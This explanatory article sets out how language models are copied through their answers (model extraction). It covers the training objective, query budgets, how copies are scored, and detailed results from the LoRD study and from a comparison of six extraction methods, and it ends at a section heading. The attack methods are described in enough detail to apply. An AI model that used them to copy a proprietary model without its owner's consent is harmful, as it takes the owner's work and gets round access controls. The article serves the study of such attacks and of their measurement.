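# Why copying a language model through its answers works for some tasks and not for others

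## How a language model is copied through its answers

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses billions of stored numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Companies such as OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access instead. A customer sends prompts, saves the answers, and can then train another model on them. Researchers call this model extraction, or imitation, when the aim is to reproduce the first model's abilities.

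The model that supplies the answers is called the victim, or the teacher if its owner permits the copying. The model that learns from them is the student (other names in the literature are local, surrogate and imitation model). RAND's *Model Extraction* describes a typical case, in which an attacker collects thousands of prompts and answers and uses them to train a student for a fraction of what the original cost. Security researchers also use the word "extraction" for attempts to recover a model's weights or its training texts, which are different from copying it through its answers. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes copying a model's function from recovering its parameters, and someone who copies only the function never sees the victim's internals.

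### The procedure

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides copying a model into writing prompts, collecting the model's responses and training a student model on them. A test on new prompts then shows whether the copying worked.

Prompts can come from almost anywhere. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) lists random words, Wikipedia text and specialist questions among the sources that earlier attackers used. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built two sets of training data to copy OpenAI's ChatGPT. For one narrow skill, answering short factual questions, they picked ten example questions with answers and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 more in the same style. For its general behaviour, they gathered conversations that were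 already public, which required no queries to OpenAI's interface. These were about 50,000 dialogues from the website ShareGPT, some 27,000 responses from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers.

When the copier has to send prompts, the number sent is called the query budget, and extra prompts help less as the budget grows. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied question-answering and classification systems built on BERT, an earlier language model from Google. In one of their tests, SQuAD, a system answers a question by selecting a stretch of text from a given passage. About 8,800 prompts produced a student that scored 72.4 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. Ten times as many prompts raised the score to 86.1, and ten times as many again raised it to 89.4, compared with 90.6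 for the victim. The middle budget would have cost about $115 at commercial prices.

Training then adjusts the student's weights so that the victim's answers become likely. The standard objective is the maximum-likelihood loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\log P_\theta\left(y_{i,j}\mid x_i,\; y_{i,<j}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $N$ for the number of collected pairs. The victim's answer to the $i$-th prompt, $x_i$, has $n_i$ tokens, where $y_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token and $y_{i,<j}$ are the tokens before it. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the student assigns to the victim's next token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the victim's answer. If that probability is 0.9, the token adds about 0.1 to the loss; if it is 0.01, the token adds about 4.6. Training therefore adjusts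 the weights most strongly for tokens to which the student assigned a low probability.

In this sum, a false statement from the victim counts as much as a correct one. Minimising the loss raises the probability of the tokens the victim produced, but doesn't directly constrain how the student divides the remaining probability among the alternatives. With few examples, the student may therefore end up memorising particular phrasings, so the test has to use prompts from outside the training set.

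### What the student could do beforehand

Almost every student model has already been pretrained, which means its developers trained it to predict missing or upcoming words across a very large body of text. Pretraining teaches it grammar, many facts and some ability to carry out tasks. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples. Extraction is usually fine-tuning on examples whose answers come from the victim.

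Krishna and colleagues measured how much pretraining helps the student. They trained QANet, a small question-answering network with 1.3 million randomly initialized weights, on answers from the BERT victim. With genuine SQuAD questions as prompts, it scored 79.5, almost the same as with the official answers (79.6), so the network was large enough to learn what the victim's answers could teach it. With Wikipedia passages and questions made of scrambled words, its score fell to 58.9, while the pretrained student scored only 4.5 points below its victim on the same kind of prompt. QANet also differs from BERT in size and design, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. But a second comparison also suggests that pretraining matters. A student built on XLNet, a stronger pretrained model, scored 89.2 when trained on the BERT victim's answers, compared with 86.1 for the BERT student.

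The question for a network with random weights is whether it can learn the task at all, but for a pretrained student it is better to ask what it still has to learn. That depends on its base ability, meaning what it could do before it saw any of the victim's answers. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly trains the model to bring out what it already has. Their imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than a pretraining corpus.

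In early extraction attacks, the gap between student and victim was rarely the problem. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked simple classifiers hosted by Amazon and BigML. A logistic regression over $d$ input features has $d+1$ unknown numbers, and $d+1$ queries are usually enough to solve for them when the service returns exact confidence values. Tramèr and colleagues copied a handwritten-digit classifier on Amazon with 650 queries and a decision tree on BigML with 4,013, and both copies matched the originals on every input they tested. Three years later, Krishna and colleagues could not solve for the victim's weights in this way, but in their main experiments student and victim both started from the same public BERT model. The student was 91.4% accurate at judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and the victim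 93.1%. Wallace and colleagues copied machine translation systems in 2020. The gap widened with ChatGPT, which was built on a private pretrained model stronger than any the public could download at the time. Gudibande and colleagues used students with at most 13 billion weights. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, used a student with 8 billion weights to copy a victim they put at 175 billion, a setup they call "Large-Victim-Small-Heist". Such a student lacks much of what the victim learned in pretraining, and the collected answers contain only samples of it.

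### What the interface returns, and how much to copy

Some interfaces return only text, while others also return probabilities for at least the most likely tokens. For the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a text-only interface returns "Canberra". An interface that includes probabilities might show 90% for Canberra and 6% for Sydney, so the copier also learns how confident the victim was and which answer was next most likely. GPT-3.5-turbo, the victim in most of Liang and colleagues' experiments, gave probabilities for at most five candidates per token. *Caliber* (2026) describes commercial services that expose such scores and *DistillGuard* (2026) treats copying through an interface as limited to the text, but both descriptions can be right because services differ.

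In authorised copying, or distillation, the teacher's full probabilities are normally available, so training can bring the student's whole distribution closer to the teacher's. The usual measure of the difference between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has a forward and a reverse form.

How much a copier loses without probabilities depends on the model being copied. Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times more queries against some classifiers when they could see only the predicted class. Krishna and colleagues lost only 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points on three classification tasks, but those tasks had just two or three possible outputs. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step, so its probabilities can reveal far more, and the result for classifiers may not apply.

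A copier can imitate one kind of behaviour, which is called task-specific imitation, or try to match the victim across all its uses, which is called broad imitation. In Model Leeching, a task-specific attack that *JudgeStealer* summarises, the attacker writes a prompt template for a single task, collects ChatGPT's responses and fine-tunes a compact model on them. Broad imitation is harder, according to Gudibande and colleagues, because the prompts must be extremely diverse and the student must also generalise as the victim does to a great many requests that the prompts didn't include.

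### Measuring a copy

Most comparisons need only the student's score before it trained on the victim's answers, its score afterwards, and the victim's score. Researchers combine these scores in different ways, and the choice can make the same result look good or bad. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Before | After | Victim | Score ratio (after ÷ victim) | Gain ratio (after ÷ before) | Share of the gap closed |
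|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 76 | 78 | 80 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Task B | 20 | 50 | 80 | 0.63 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

The share of the gap closed is the student's improvement divided by the initial gap between the student and the victim: (after − before) ÷ (victim − before). *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) uses a fraction of the same form, "performance gap recovered", for the opposite situation, in which a strong model trains on a weaker one's answers.

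The victim's answers added two points to the student's score on task A and thirty on task B. The score ratio still makes task A look easy to copy and task B hard, because on task A the student already scored almost as high as the victim. The share of the gap closed is the same on both tasks, but it is more sensitive to noise when the gap is small. The gap on task A is only four points, so one point of noise in the "after" score changes the share by 0.25. On task B, the same noise changes it by less than 0.02.

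A high score ratio can also come from an easy test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, Krishna and colleagues' victim got 76.1% right and their student 66.8%, a score ratio of 0.88. But a program that always gave the more common answer would have got 62.1%, a ratio of 0.82. The student closed about a third of the gap between that program and the victim. With fifty times as many prompts, it got 72.7% right and closed about three quarters of the gap.

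Liang and colleagues call the score ratio "fidelity" and the gain ratio "performance-up". The first name can be confusing, because in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) fidelity means agreement with the victim, even where the victim is wrong. Krishna and colleagues' SQuAD student agreed with its victim at 86.6 on genuine questions but only at 59.2 on new prompts of the scrambled sort it had trained on. They took this as a sign that the copy is not functionally equivalent to the original. That is probably true, but the 59.2 is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because five victims that they trained identically, except for the random starting point, agreed with one another at only 53.0 on such prompts.

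Output similarity is a still looser measure of how closely the student's text resembles the victim's, whether or not either is correct. Gudibande and colleagues looked at prompts to which ChatGPT had responded with a list. Before imitation training, the student also produced a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of imitation data, it did so 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a second response from ChatGPT. The student nearly matched ChatGPT's own consistency on this measure, but the same students could write a well-organised explanation that was wrong throughout. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), students' responses moved closer in meaning to their teachers' after training, but a classifier could still tell some of them apart.

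### Prompt, memory and procedure

A student has to copy different things from the victim depending on where the information for an answer comes from. In input-grounded tasks, the information is in the prompt. Someone who asks for a summary of a chat between two friends has supplied everything the summary should contain, and SQuAD's answers are by design stretches of the passage. In knowledge-dependent tasks, the information is in the model's weights. The answer to "name of the bird in the lion king" is "Zazu", which doesn't appear in the prompt. In other tasks, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers, the answer may not be written down anywhere, and the model has to work it out by a procedure.

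Few real tasks require only recall or only reasoning. If one friend in the chat writes that she is "stuck at Heathrow", a good summary may say that she is at an airport, which requires recalling what Heathrow is. Answering which of two film directors was born first requires recalling two dates and then comparing them. A word problem about a train journey gives the distances in the prompt, but solving it also requires recalling that an hour has sixty minutes. The labels therefore describe where most of the difficulty lies.

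The distinction matters for copying because an answer teaches the student something different in each case. Krishna and colleagues trained a SQuAD student entirely on passages of random words, with questions drawn from the same words, and it still scored 79.1 on real questions. The passages contained no facts to pass on, but the answers could teach the student how to choose a stretch of text that fits a question, which applies to any passage. Learning one fact doesn't help in the same way. A student that learns about Zazu, for example, is no closer to knowing who plays the medical examiner in *Hawaii Five-O*. How much an answer teaches about a procedure depends largely on what the victim writes out. To learn how to do the next multiplication, the student needs to see the written steps, called the reasoning trace, as well as the product.

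## Extraction results task by task

In a study presented at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Liang and colleagues had one student copy one victim on ten datasets. Because the models stayed the same, they can't explain the differences between tasks. The victim was GPT-3.5-turbo and the student was Llama3-8B, a model whose weights Meta publishes. The paper's list of models links to the "Instruct" version, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so the student could attempt every task before it saw any of the victim's answers.

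### The LoRD experiment

The ten datasets cover five kinds of task. In translation, the model puts Czech, German and Finnish sentences into English (WMT16). In question answering, it chooses which of two methods would achieve an everyday physical goal (PIQA) or answers questions that invite a popular misconception (TruthfulQA). In text-to-SQL, it turns a question about a table into SQL, the language of database queries (WikiSQL and Spider). In data-to-text, it writes a sentence from a few pieces of information (E2E NLG) or a few given words (CommonGen). In summarisation, it shortens Reddit posts (TLDR), news articles (CNN/Daily Mail) and short chats (SAMSum).

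Liang and colleagues sent only 16 queries for each language pair and 64 for every other dataset, because the student learned from the first few answers and improved only slightly afterwards. Krishna and colleagues' question-answering student needed far more prompts, but it started from a model that had not been trained to answer questions.

The study compares two ways of training on the answers. Plain training minimises the maximum-likelihood loss. LoRD, short for Locality Reinforced Distillation, also uses text that the student writes itself. For each prompt $x$, the student writes two responses. After a round of training, LoRD checks which of them has gained more probability. It treats that response as the better one, $y^+$, and the other as the worse one, $y^-$, on the theory that training towards the victim's answer also makes similar responses more likely. It then minimises a loss built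 from two terms:

$$\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_\theta(y^+\mid x)} + \text{clip}\left(\log\frac{P_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{P_\theta(y_{vic}\mid x)}\right)$$

The first term moves the student towards $y^+$ and away from $y^-$. The second moves it towards the victim's answer, $y_{vic}$, and the clip function limits how strongly it does so. If the probability of $y^+$ is still low and hasn't risen enough, LoRD uses the victim's answer in its place. Both ways of training need only one answer from the victim per prompt.

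LoRD is meant to stop the student from memorising the victim's phrasing. Liang and colleagues tested this by measuring how well the student's ranking of candidate tokens correlated with the victim's. The correlation fell from 0.78 on training prompts to 0.27 on new ones for the plainly trained student, but only from 0.88 to 0.64 for the LoRD student. However, the two students had almost the same KL divergence from the victim on new prompts (0.032 and 0.033), so the evidence that LoRD generalises better is mixed.

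The table gives accuracy for question answering and ROUGE-L for everything else. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference answer from the dataset, so a student can score higher than its victim. All scores range from 0 to 100, and the last three columns use the score after plain training.

| Task | Dataset | Victim | Student before | After plain training | After LoRD | Score ratio | Gain ratio | Share of gap closed |
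|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Czech–English | 60.4 | 34.8 | 52.6 | 53.8 | 0.87 | 1.51 | 0.70 |
| | German–English | 65.2 | 35.9 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 0.88 | 1.60 | 0.73 |
| | Finnish–English | 55.7 | 32.0 | 44.9 | 48.5 | 0.81 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Question answering | PIQA | 82.8 | 62.2 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 0.92 | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| | TruthfulQA | 41.4 | 39.1 | 38.1 | 40.8 | 0.92 | 0.97 | below 0 |
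| Text-to-SQL | WikiSQL | 59.7 | 33.2 | 55.8 | 56.7 | 0.93 | 1.68 | 0.85 |
| | Spider | 21.8 | 12.7 | 14.3 | 18.8 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.18 |
| Data-to-text | E2E NLG | 51.4 | 35.9 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 0.94 |
| | CommonGen | 36.1 | 21.6 | 35.1 | 34.6 | 0.97 | 1.63 | 0.93 |
| Summarisation | TLDR | 18.4 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 18.0 | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.25 |
| | CNN/Daily Mail | 28.2 | 18.8 | 19.3 | 19.1 | 0.68 | 1.03 | 0.05 |
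| | SAMSum | 31.6 | 25.5 | 31.0 | 30.2 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 0.90 |

LoRD did better than plain training on translation, text-to-SQL and both question-answering sets, with the largest gain, 4.5 points, on Spider. On data-to-text and summarisation, plain training scored slightly higher on all five datasets, although most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

Liang and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups by score ratio and gain ratio:

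- **High score ratio, high gain ratio:** data-to-text and text-to-SQL. The student starts far behind and nearly catches up.
- **High score ratio, low gain ratio:** question answering and summarisation. The student was already close to the victim.
- **Low score ratio, high gain ratio:** translation. The student improves a great deal and still stays behind.

Some datasets don't fit their group when measured by ROUGE-L. Spider has the lowest score ratio in the table after plain training. LoRD raises it to 0.86, still below Czech (0.89) and German (0.90). CNN/Daily Mail has a ratio of 0.68 with either method, far below every translation result.

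### Whether missing knowledge explains the gaps

Liang and colleagues conclude that extraction can transfer abilities within a domain but may work poorly on tasks that require extra knowledge, such as translation and question answering. Yet their chart groups question answering with summarisation, with a high score ratio. The two question-answering datasets differ so much that neither description fits both.

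On TruthfulQA, the victim had almost no advantage for the student to copy, scoring 41.4 to the student's 39.1 before training. This 2.3-point gap is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 17 points after plain training and about 5 after LoRD. A student trained on the victim's token probabilities scored 46.3, higher than the victim. Plain training lowered the student's average score, yet the student still scored 92% as high as the victim. That ratio therefore doesn't measure how well the student learned.

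The test also looks faulty. Each question had two options, so random guessing would get about 50% right, but every model scored lower. Precision was exactly 0.500 for every model, and recall was always half the accuracy, apart from rounding. Averaging precision and recall over the two options produces this pattern if the right answer is always in the same position. A model that tended to pick the other position would then score below chance regardless of its knowledge, and training could change its score just by changing that tendency.

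PIQA left more room to learn, with the victim 20.6 points ahead of the student. Plain training closed about two thirds of that gap, and LoRD closed about four fifths. On German translation, they closed 73% and 78%. By share of the gap closed, PIQA resembles translation, as the study's text suggests, and both trail data-to-text. Training on the victim's token probabilities made no difference on PIQA (75.9, compared with 76.0 for plain training), although the interface revealed only a few of them.

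The claims about summarisation are also too general. Liang and colleagues call the remaining gap between student and victim negligible, at under 1% on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. Their results show this only for TLDR with LoRD, where the student scored 86.2 and the victim 87.1. The gap was 1.7 points on SAMSum with LoRD and 2.8 on CNN/Daily Mail with either method. The ROUGE-L scores support the claim better on two datasets, since the plainly trained student came within a point of the victim on SAMSum and outscored it on TLDR. But on CNN/Daily Mail, plain training raised ROUGE-L only from 18.8 to 19.3, compared with the victim's 28.2.

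Only TruthfulQA fits another claim in the study's introduction, that the student is just 0 to 3 percentage points behind on tasks that need extra knowledge. With LoRD, the gap was 4.3 points on PIQA, and on translation about 5 points by BERTScore and 6 to 7 by ROUGE-L.

The share of the gap closed gives the knowledge explanation some support. After plain training, it was at least 0.85 on data-to-text, WikiSQL, TLDR and SAMSum, compared with 0.54 to 0.73 on translation and PIQA. But apart from TruthfulQA, the lowest shares were on CNN/Daily Mail and Spider, where the prompt supplies the article or the table. None of the ten datasets tests recall of an isolated fact, such as the name of a film character. TruthfulQA comes closest, but its results are inconclusive. The LoRD study therefore provides evidence about translation but only weak evidence about factual recall.

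### How much of the gain is format

The student improved on many tasks after a few dozen examples, which is too few to teach it much Finnish or SQL. The ROUGE-L scores suggest a simpler explanation for part of the improvement.

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and the reference, even if other words come between them. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the answer, and recall is the same length divided by that of the reference. The reported score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose the reference translation is "the train left at noon" and the model writes "Here is the translation: the train left at noon". The translation is perfect, so recall is 1, but only five of the nine words count towards precision, which lowers F1 to 0.71.

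Dividing recall by precision gives the length of the answer relative to the reference. With average scores the result is only approximate, but the pattern is clear:

| Dataset | Victim | Student before | After plain training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| CommonGen | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| TLDR | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| SAMSum | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 1.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 |

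On the first four datasets, the student's answers were about three or four times as long as the reference before training, and close to the victim's length afterwards. Recall fell on all four, meaning the answers covered less of the reference after training, but the score rose because they contained much less text that wasn't in the reference. On SAMSum, for example, recall fell from 61.8 to 49.8 while precision rose from 17.0 to 25.2. The student may have dropped introductory remarks, explanations of the SQL query or unnecessary detail in summaries.

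E2E NLG is a partial exception because recall also rose, from 49.4 to 54.2. The student therefore also learned to choose or order words more like the reference does.

On CNN/Daily Mail, the student never learned to match the length of the victim's summaries. Its answers stayed about seven times as long as the reference and contained most of the reference's words, as they would if it repeated much of the article. Truncation may be the cause, because Liang and colleagues limited training sequences to between 128 and 4,096 tokens, depending on the task, and a long article could have left little or no room for the victim's summary. If so, the poor result reflects the training set-up more than the difficulty of summarising news.

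Format may matter for translation too. The student's ROUGE-L on German rose by 21 points after training on 16 sentences, and from so few examples it most likely learned to give only the translation. That would explain the large gain ratio. The remaining gap would then be closer to a real difference in translation ability. Liang and colleagues suggest, partly from tests with students of different sizes, that the student needs to know some of the language beforehand.

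### How the choice of score changes the ranking

Whether news summarisation or German translation looks easier to copy depends on the score. These are the results after plain training:

| Dataset and score | Victim | Student before | Student after | Score ratio | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, BERTScore | 87.1 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| German–English, BERTScore | 96.5 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
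| CNN/Daily Mail, ROUGE-L | 28.2 | 18.8 | 19.3 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| German–English, ROUGE-L | 65.2 | 35.9 | 57.3 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The student reached 97% of the victim's BERTScore on CNN/Daily Mail and 94% on German. It reached 68% and 88% of the victim's ROUGE-L, respectively. The student's BERTScore on CNN/Daily Mail was already 97% of the victim's before training, so that result has little to do with copying.

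BERTScore compares meanings instead of exact words. A language model turns each token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token's context. As *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024) sets out, the calculation then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. For a reference $x$ and a model's answer $\hat{x}$, recall is

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i\in x}\;\max_{\hat{x}_j\in\hat{x}}\; x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j$$

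where $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the reference and $x_i^{\top}\hat{x}_j$ is the similarity of two vectors, at most 1. Precision makes the same calculation starting from the answer's tokens, and F1 combines the two. If the answer has "departed" where the reference has "left", ROUGE-L counts a miss, while BERTScore gives most of the credit. But "the train left at midnight" also resembles "the train left at noon" closely on both measures, so neither is a test of whether the answer is true.

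The formula gives every token its best available match, and even unrelated English sentences contain tokens with fairly similar vectors. Scores can in theory run from −1 to 1, but *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the measure, reports a much narrower range in practice, perhaps because of how language models arrange their vectors. According to the software's download page on PyPI, good and bad texts get very similar scores when the vectors come from RoBERTa, a commonly used language model, though the better text still ranks higher.

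*BERTScore* proposes a correction. Its method takes the average score of a million pairs of random sentences as a floor, $b$, and rescales every score $s$:

$$s' = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

After rescaling, an unrelated sentence scores about 0 and a perfect match still scores 1. In an example from CERN's *bert-score 0.3.13*, a hosted copy of the software, a raw score of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a floor of about 0.83. Liang and colleagues don't name the language model behind their BERTScores, but if that floor applies, the victim's 87.1 on CNN/Daily Mail would become about 24 and the student's 84.3 about 7. The ratio of the student's score to the victim's would drop from 0.97 to 0.30. For German it would drop from 0.94 to 0.54, so the two tasks would rank in the same order as they do under ROUGE-L.

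Rescaling doesn't change the share of the gap closed, because subtracting one score from another cancels the floor, and dividing one difference by another cancels the factor $1-b$. This share is higher for German than for CNN/Daily Mail on both BERTScore and ROUGE-L.

The two scores can still give different estimates of how much a student learned. On WikiSQL, plain training closed 85% of the gap by ROUGE-L but 20% by BERTScore. On Spider, the victim's BERTScore (80.6) was below the untrained student's (81.2), so there was no gap to close. Neither score measures success well for SQL, because two queries can use different words and return the same rows.

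### Six methods with the same two models

All of these results come from students that practised on the task of the test. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, came closer to broad imitation. Their victim was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and their student Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both from Meta. They drew up a pool of prompts in which 80% were real users' requests to chatbots and the rest came from eleven public datasets of maths, science, factual and common-sense questions. Each method could send 1,000 queries. Besides LoRD, Liu and colleagues tested five methods:

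- SeqKD is plain training on the victim's full responses.
- Model Leeching puts each query into a template and trains only on the answer text that it picks out of the response.
- QEDKS grows its own queries from three starting questions. It wrote 498 more from templates and 499 as follow-ups to the victim's responses.
- SODA takes the student that SeqKD has trained and teaches it to prefer the victim's responses to its own.
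- GAD trains a second model to tell the student's responses from the victim's and uses its verdicts to improve the student.

The students then took six tests. ARC-Challenge (ARC in the table) has school science questions, MMLU has exam questions from many subjects, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a text. WinoGrande involves working out what an ambiguous word refers to, and GSM8K has arithmetic word problems. The version of TruthfulQA used here differs from Liang and colleagues' two-option test. The last column is the BERTScore, with the floor removed, between the student's and the victim's responses to 3,000 other prompts.

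| Method | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | GSM8K | Average accuracy | Output similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 51.9 | 72.2 | 58.6 | 31.8 | 67.3 | 84.8 | 61.1 | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | 56.0 | 72.2 | 63.4 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 77.5 | 61.1 | 0.073 |
| LoRD | 49.2 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 33.4 | 64.6 | 84.5 | 57.4 | 0.289 |
| SODA | 52.0 | 72.1 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 66.9 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 0.338 |
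| GAD | 48.4 | 70.8 | 35.1 | 26.2 | 68.3 | 86.1 | 55.8 | 0.148 |
| QEDKS | 50.3 | 66.8 | 58.5 | 33.9 | 61.0 | 84.1 | 59.1 | 0.349 |

SeqKD, Model Leeching and SODA have the same average accuracy, but Model Leeching is almost five points ahead of SeqKD on MMLU and more than seven behind on GSM8K. GAD has the best score on GSM8K and by far the worst on MMLU. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so each score on it has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and Liu and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs.

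The answer format may explain much of Model Leeching's results. On every test except GSM8K, the student writes nothing, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers and take the most probable one as its answer. Training on bare answers could help here by making those probabilities more useful when the student has to answer immediately. On GSM8K, the student has to work out a number in writing, and training on answers without the working is poor preparation for that. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation separately.

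In Liu and colleagues' experiment, LoRD scored 3.7 points below plain training on average, although it had done better than plain training on half of Liang and colleagues' datasets. Liu and colleagues trained on mixed prompts and ran LoRD for one round, whereas Liang and colleagues trained on one task at a time and ran it for 512 rounds. The lower score is a reason to doubt that LoRD helps in general, but it doesn't contradict the earlier results.

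### Similar answers and correct answers

Model Leeching nearly ties for the best average accuracy but has the lowest output similarity. QEDKS has the highest similarity, with an average accuracy two points below Model Leeching's. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the training examples. QEDKS trains its student on complete responses, so the student writes as the victim does. Model Leeching's student trains only on short extracts, which can teach it to pick the right option but not to write a full response.

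This probably accounts for Model Leeching's low similarity. It is less convincing for QEDKS, because SeqKD also trains on complete responses and QEDKS leads it by only 0.012. Removing the floor also widens the gaps between scores. If the floor is about 0.83, the raw BERTScores would have been roughly 0.89 for SeqKD and 0.84 for Model Leeching, which are much closer together.

Liu and colleagues also measured repetition, as the share of four-token sequences in a response that had already appeared in it. This share was 56% for GAD and between 5% and 19% for the other methods. GAD's student did best on two of the six tests even though its ordinary writing had become badly repetitive. An evaluation limited to multiple-choice questions would not have revealed the repetition.

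### The missing starting point and the query budget

These accuracies don't show how much a student learned, because Liu and colleagues give no scores for the student before training or for the victim in the main results or the appendix. A score of 84.8 on GSM8K could mean that SeqKD transferred a lot of arithmetic ability, or that the student already had it.

The appendix does have results for students trained on just 100 queries, which are the nearest substitute:

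| Method | Accuracy, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Similarity, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7 | 61.1 | 56.3 | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| QEDKS | 59.9 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| SODA | 60.9 | 61.1 | 61.4 | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |

SeqKD adjusted the weights once for every 32 examples and went through the data once, so 100 queries allowed only three or four small adjustments, which can hardly have changed the student. The four methods also gave almost the same similarity at this budget, as expected if each student was still close to its starting point. The untrained student's average accuracy was therefore probably around 60 or 61.

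If so, training on 1,000 answers from a model almost nine times its size barely improved the student's accuracy, and LoRD and GAD lowered it. The high similarity of QEDKS may likewise reflect how alike the two Llama models were before training. Testing the untrained student would settle both points.

More queries didn't steadily improve accuracy or similarity. Between 100 and 10,000 queries, SODA gained 0.6 points of accuracy and SeqKD stayed about level. Model Leeching lost 5.4 points, almost all of them after the first 1,000 queries, and QEDKS lost 2.2. For SeqKD and SODA, similarity fell by more than half, and repetition rose from 12% to 46% for SeqKD and 41% for SODA.

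Liu and colleagues attribute these patterns to how each method collects queries and trains on the responses. For example, Model Leeching trains on bare answers, so its student writes less like the victim as the number of answers grows. This doesn't explain SeqKD's drop in similarity. SeqKD trained on the victim's full responses, and the similarity test used prompts from the same pool, so more examples should have brought the student closer to the victim. The rise in repetition suggests a problem in training or in how the student ended its responses. Until the cause is known, the drop is weak evidence that extra answers themselves do harm.

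Liang and colleagues found that PIQA scores rose with the number of queries and then levelled off, but their student models were trained specifically for that test. By contrast, only a small part of Liu and colleagues' query pool resembled any one of their tests, and training on queries such as requests for cover letters does little to improve a student model's MMLU score.

The ranking of the methods also changed with the models. Liu and colleagues used a second pair, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, mainly to test defences, but also trained some students on unaltered responses for comparison. Among these students, QEDKS averaged 63.3 in accuracy and SeqKD 57.6, whereas with the Llama models QEDKS was two points behind. The Qwen student was a base model that, unlike the Llama student, had not been trained to follow instructions, so it probably had more to gain from the victim's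 responses. But QEDKS also used a learning rate ten times higher than SeqKD's and went through its data twice, so its lead may come from more training rather than better queries.

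## Summarisation and other tasks whose content is in the prompt

Because the prompt supplies the facts for a summary, the student only has to learn which of them to keep and how to present them. It learned most of this in pretraining, so a few dozen answers from the victim may be enough to teach it the rest, though that doesn't guarantee its summaries will be accurate.

### One dialogue and its summary

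*Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reprints a conversation from SAMSum, the collection of short chats that Liang and colleagues also used. Pam reminds Robert that he offered to help with Tom's birthday. She has to shop, cook and clean, so she has no time to pick up balloons from a store in the city centre. Robert agrees to go and asks her to text him the address.

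A good summary might read, "Pam has no time to pick up balloons for Tom's birthday. Robert will collect them once she texts him the address." The table separates what the prompt supplies from what the student has to know about writing summaries.

| Part of the summary | What the prompt supplies | What the student has learned |
|---|---|---|
| "Pam", "Robert", "Tom's birthday", "balloons" | The names and things | To name the people involved |
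| "has no time to pick up" | Pam's explanation | To write "Pam has" where she wrote "I have" |
| "Robert will collect them" | Robert's "No problem" | To report a casual reply as an agreement |
| Nothing about cooking, thanks or the winking face | All three | To leave out small talk and side details |
| Two neutral sentences with no introduction | Nothing | Length, format and tone |

The facts change with every chat, but the entries in the last column stay much the same. A pretrained student that has the chat in its prompt will probably already give a high probability to "balloons" after "no time to pick up", so training on that word changes it little. If the student would otherwise begin with "Here is a summary", training on the victim's opening word "Pam" changes it a lot, and the next example changes it in the same direction. That fits the LoRD result on SAMSum, where 64 examples brought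 the student's summaries down to about the victim's length.

### Whether fine-tuning only brings out existing abilities

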